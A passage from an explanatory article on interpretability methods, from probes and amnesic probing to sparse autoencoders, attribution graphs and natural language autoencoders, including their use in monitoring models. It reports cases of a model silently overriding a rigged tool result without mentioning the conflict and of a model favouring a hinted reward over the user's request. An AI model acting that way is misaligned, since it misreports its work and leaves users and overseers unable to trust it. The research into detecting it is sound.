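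They then trained probes to tell past from present tense in other sentences, a task where guessing would give 50% accuracy. For one recurrent network, probe accuracy was 82.8%. For the same type of network trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses, it was 82.9%. Probe accuracy was therefore almost the same whether or not tense could have been useful in training.

Much of the information about tense came from the word embeddings, which the researchers took from an earlier model. In a separate comparison on the full training data, probes were 82.5% accurate with those embeddings and 61.4% accurate when the network started from random ones. But even with random embeddings, the probes did better than chance on networks trained only on the past tense.

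A test with artificial data suggests why. The texts were strings of the letters "a" and "b", and the correct label depended only on whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. The network did not need this letter for the task, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden states encoded it less, so a network may retain irrelevant information partly because it has spare capacity.

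These experiments, which used small networks, show that a probe gives similar results for a property a model could have used and for one it had no reason to use. They don't show that models generally ignore tense.

### Removing a property

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove it and see what happens. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this in four steps:

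1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Remove from the states the directions that the probe relied on.
3. Train another probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does appreciably better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered states to the rest of the model and compare its outputs with the original ones.

Removing anything from a hidden state may damage it, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. They applied the method to the last layer of BERT, which predicts the word at each position. Its accuracy before any removal was about 94% because the word was visible in the input in this test.

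| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Starts of phrases | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

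Elazar and colleagues tested six properties and found almost no correlation between how accurately a probe could detect a property and how much removing it hurt BERT's performance, though six is a small sample. A probe could find the starts of phrases fairly well, but BERT did no worse without this information. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions.

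They conclude that grammatical relations are also important for predicting words, but this is less certain. BERT's hidden states contain only 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions leaves little information of any kind. When the researchers repeated the test with the words hidden from BERT, removing grammatical relations and removing random directions both reduced accuracy to 4.7%. By their own rule, this tie provides no evidence that the model uses grammatical relations.

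Another check supports the same conclusion. After removing a property, they gave its correct value back to the model and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% for detailed parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had probably removed other information too.

Finding no effect is also limited evidence that the model doesn't use the information, because the method removes only what a linear probe can find and tests only the layers after the removal. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use the starts of phrases in an earlier layer.

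Amnesic probing tests whether the model's output changes when researchers remove a property from the state, rather than whether they can predict the property from it. It can therefore also provide a local explanation. For example, researchers could remove the part-of-speech directions from the state at "unpredictable" and see whether the classifier's output of 0.91 changes. This would measure the effect on one prediction, even though the directions would come from thousands of sentences.

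### Concepts and classes

TCAV, one of the methods that taxonomies classify inconsistently, combines a probe with gradients to explain a class of predictions. To find out whether praise for the acting matters to the film-review classifier, a researcher would:

1. Collect some reviews that praise the acting and some random ones, and train a linear probe to separate their hidden states. The probe provides a direction for the concept.
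2. Take a review that belongs to the positive class, and use the gradient to estimate whether moving its hidden state slightly in that direction would raise the score for "positive".
3. Repeat this for many positive reviews and report the share for which the score would rise.

The result describes a whole class, although each gradient behind it comes from one review. It is better evidence that the model uses the concept than a probe's accuracy is, because the gradients measure how the output responds. But the percentage ignores the size of the response, so a concept that raised every score slightly would get 100%, and one that raised half of them greatly would get 50%.

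### When do local explanations add up to a global one?

SP-LIME picks a few representative texts from a sample by comparing their LIME explanations. Suppose that LIME gives these invented weights to words in three reviews:

| | "best" | "comedy" | "dull" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review A | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Review B | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Review C | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Importance over the sample | √0.81 = 0.90 | √0.04 = 0.20 | √0.25 = 0.50 |

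A word's importance is the square root of the sum of the absolute values of its weights. SP-LIME picks reviews one at a time, each time choosing the one that adds the most importance not yet covered. If the user has time to read two, it picks review A (0.90 + 0.20 = 1.10) and then review C, which adds 0.50. Review B adds nothing because A already covers "best".

The user ends up with two well-chosen local explanations. Whether they amount to a global explanation depends on the classifier. If it gives each word a fixed weight, one local explanation is enough to establish the effect of "best". If words interact, a summary can mislead. For example, a classifier for all kinds of reviews might add 0.3 for "unpredictable" in thriller reviews and subtract 0.3 in car reviews. The word's average effect over equal numbers of both would be zero, which would suggest that it doesn't matter. SP-LIME avoids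 this by ignoring the signs, but its importance score then doesn't show whether the word raises or lowers the classifier's score.

A better summary would be that "unpredictable" counts in favour of thrillers and against cars. Someone could apply this rule to a new review and check the result against the classifier's output. It seems right to call a collection of local explanations global to the extent that people can use it to predict the model's behaviour on texts outside the sample. The sample must also be representative, since averaging over film reviews would not reveal how the classifier treats the word in car reviews.

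The Jacobian lens, a recent tool for reading a language model's intermediate layers, faces the same difficulty. A Jacobian is a table of gradients that shows how each number in one layer responds to each number in another. It is exact only for small changes around one input. The lens averages the Jacobians from many positions in many texts into one linear map per layer, which researchers apply to any hidden state. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that some positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt the average. Their improved version groups similar hidden states, computes a map for each group, and combines the maps with learned weights, which in practice mostly discard the groups that give poor results. The new lens did better on their tests, so how researchers combine local results can matter as much as how many they collect.

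### Sparse autoencoders

More recent methods for studying the inside of language models also combine results from many texts with results from one:

| Method | What researchers learn from many texts | What belongs to one input | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | A set of features and their labels | Which features are active, and how strongly | Reconstructing hidden states, predicting where a feature is active, changing the feature |
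| Attribution graph | The features that the graph connects | The links between them for one prompt | Changing a feature in the original model |
| Activation-to-text tool | A model that translates hidden states | A description of one hidden state | Reconstructing the state, checking claims, predicting behaviour |

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few components:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

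Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is a number that shows how active the feature is in this state. There may be millions of features, but training keeps most of the f values at zero. At the word "best", for instance, one feature for superlatives and another for praise might be active. (A "feature" in feature attribution is usually an input word, so the two uses of the term differ.)

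The directions are global, since they come from a large corpus and stay the same for every text, while the f values are local. Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need anyone to choose a property in advance, but someone has to interpret each feature afterwards. Usually a person or a language model looks at the texts that activate the feature most and writes a label. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a system that writes and scores these labels automatically.

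A feature's label can be accurate without explaining a prediction. If a feature is active on every superlative, "superlatives" is a good label, but the model may not use the feature, just as it may not use a property that a probe finds. Researchers have to strengthen or suppress the feature to see whether the output changes.

A sparse autoencoder is also a kind of surrogate. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata objects that researchers train a second model to approximate the network and then study that instead. The usual justification is that individual neurons seem to respond to unrelated things, so researchers have to separate the concepts first. Cammarata thinks this is mostly a mistake. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative sides separately and estimated that roughly 90% of these sides have one main function. He didn't yet understand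 2% to 4%.

If he is right, researchers can often study neurons directly and avoid the errors of a surrogate. He acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job rather than two. Researchers who knew a neuron's job would also still not know whether it mattered to a particular answer.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of how features combine to produce one output. Its points are features, and its links are their estimated effects on later features and on the output. Anthropic researchers, who developed the method in 2025, replaced parts of the network with a surrogate built from features, ran it on a single prompt, and used gradients to estimate the effects of each active feature.

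Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used such a graph in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* to investigate a strange answer from Claude Opus 4.6. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model read the question, before it used the tool. That feature influenced the answer more than the "ends in 92" feature that was active on the tool's output. The model had apparently worked out the answer before using the tool and relied on its own result.

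This graph is a local explanation, and more specific than most. It applies to one answer to one prompt, and the model might handle another sum differently. But its parts are global, because the "ends in 91" feature has the same direction in every text. To explain the model's arithmetic in general using such graphs, researchers would have to show that the same links appear across many problems.

The surrogate is the main reason for doubt. In the 2025 version, the researchers copied the original model's attention weights for the prompt and added a correction for whatever the features missed. This guarantees that the surrogate's output exactly matches the model's for that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the links are right. A better test is to suppress a feature in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Even if the graph passes this test, it leaves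 out how the model computed its attention weights, because the surrogate only copies them.

### Turning hidden states into text

Other tools use a language model to describe hidden states in words. Activation oracles answer questions about a state, such as what language the text is in. *LatentQA* presents such a model as a more expressive probe. This expressiveness is useful but also a risk, because Hewitt and Liang's experiments showed that expressive probes can learn a task themselves, and a language model is about as expressive as a probe can be.

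A natural language autoencoder describes a state without a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build it from two copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives the hidden state at one token and writes a short description.
2. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the original state.
3. Training rewards the pair when the recovered state is close to the original.

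They measure success as

variance explained = 1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error of always guessing the average state)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. For three Claude models, the scores reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The verbaliser learns from a large corpus, but each description covers one state at one token, which is narrower than a local explanation of a whole answer. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about ten thousand tokens.

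The descriptions can lead to useful discoveries. For the arithmetic problem, they suggested that the model had calculated 491 in advance, and the attribution graph later supported this. In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which led the researchers to faulty training data where someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

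Some experiments show that the descriptions capture information that affects the output. In one, Claude completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese", and a few similar details. They used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into hidden states, then added the difference to the model's own state. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the poem with "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and some of the endings were odd.

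The word "mouse" appeared in the edited description, so the change might just have made the model more likely to write it. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered the model's state to match, it gave odd numbers much more often. Neither word names a number, so the edit seems to have changed how the model treated the reward. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt.

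### Does a good reconstruction mean a good description?

The descriptions also contain false statements. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned. Statements about the general theme were more often right than statements about specific details, and statements that recurred at several tokens were more often right than isolated ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false statements stayed roughly constant during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), working with three other model families in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, developed a training method that curbs the growth of such errors.

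Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests only whether a text contains enough information to identify a state, not whether it describes the state correctly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own results support this. When they deleted a false statement from a description, the reconstruction worsened more if the statement was related to the passage than if it was irrelevant. A false statement can still help the reconstructor, for example by naming the wrong king from the right dynasty.

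Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide more direct evidence. They trained the autoencoders on Qwen3-8B and tested them on several tasks. All scores improved during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, reconstruction kept improving but some scores fell, including the score for naming a method the model might have used to solve a mathematics problem.

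In the same study, Bazzani and Mossing also found evidence in favor of these tools. They asked Qwen3-8B for facts such as the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the question, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of its own hidden states than from the essay. The descriptions therefore revealed information that the model had encoded but could not reliably report.

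That result shows what the states contain. As with probes, it is harder to show why the model gave an answer. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) makes the distinction explicit by calling a statement faithful if it is true of the hidden state, whether or not it describes what the model does with that state.

Bazzani and Mossing used misleading hints to test for causes. Qwen3-8B saw 30 questions with a black square beside the correct answer, followed by one with the square beside a wrong answer. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the square to see whether its answer changed. A second model had to judge, from a description of the hidden state at the square, whether the hint had caused the mistake. Performance on this task stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, and none of their changes to the tool helped.

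*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders in a similar way. A predictor, with or without help from one of the tools, reads a conversation and estimates whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing report that several such tools, including natural language autoencoders, did not improve predictions compared with reading the conversation alone. They suggest that hidden states may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

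This may not be the whole explanation. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a simple linear probe could find information about a hint in the hidden states, but none of three kinds of more expressive tool turned it into text that a monitoring model could use. Two natural language autoencoders closed 73% and 77% of the gap to a perfect score on identification, but no tool exceeded 5% on telling whether the model had followed a hint.

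The translating model can also develop blind spots. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines oracles trained on the hidden states of a model that constantly represents some hidden concept. These oracles can learn not to report the concept, even though they are exposed to it throughout training, so a concept may be present even when an oracle doesn't mention it.

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried for years to explain the mechanisms of neural networks completely. Such an explanation would have been global in the fullest sense. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

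According to Lindsey, translating hidden states into text is proving more practical, and Anthropic already uses such tools for some of its monitoring. These tools are increasingly needed because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. But the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Its investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on knowing which part of the context caused a decision, and the experiments with hints suggest that the tools still identify this poorly.
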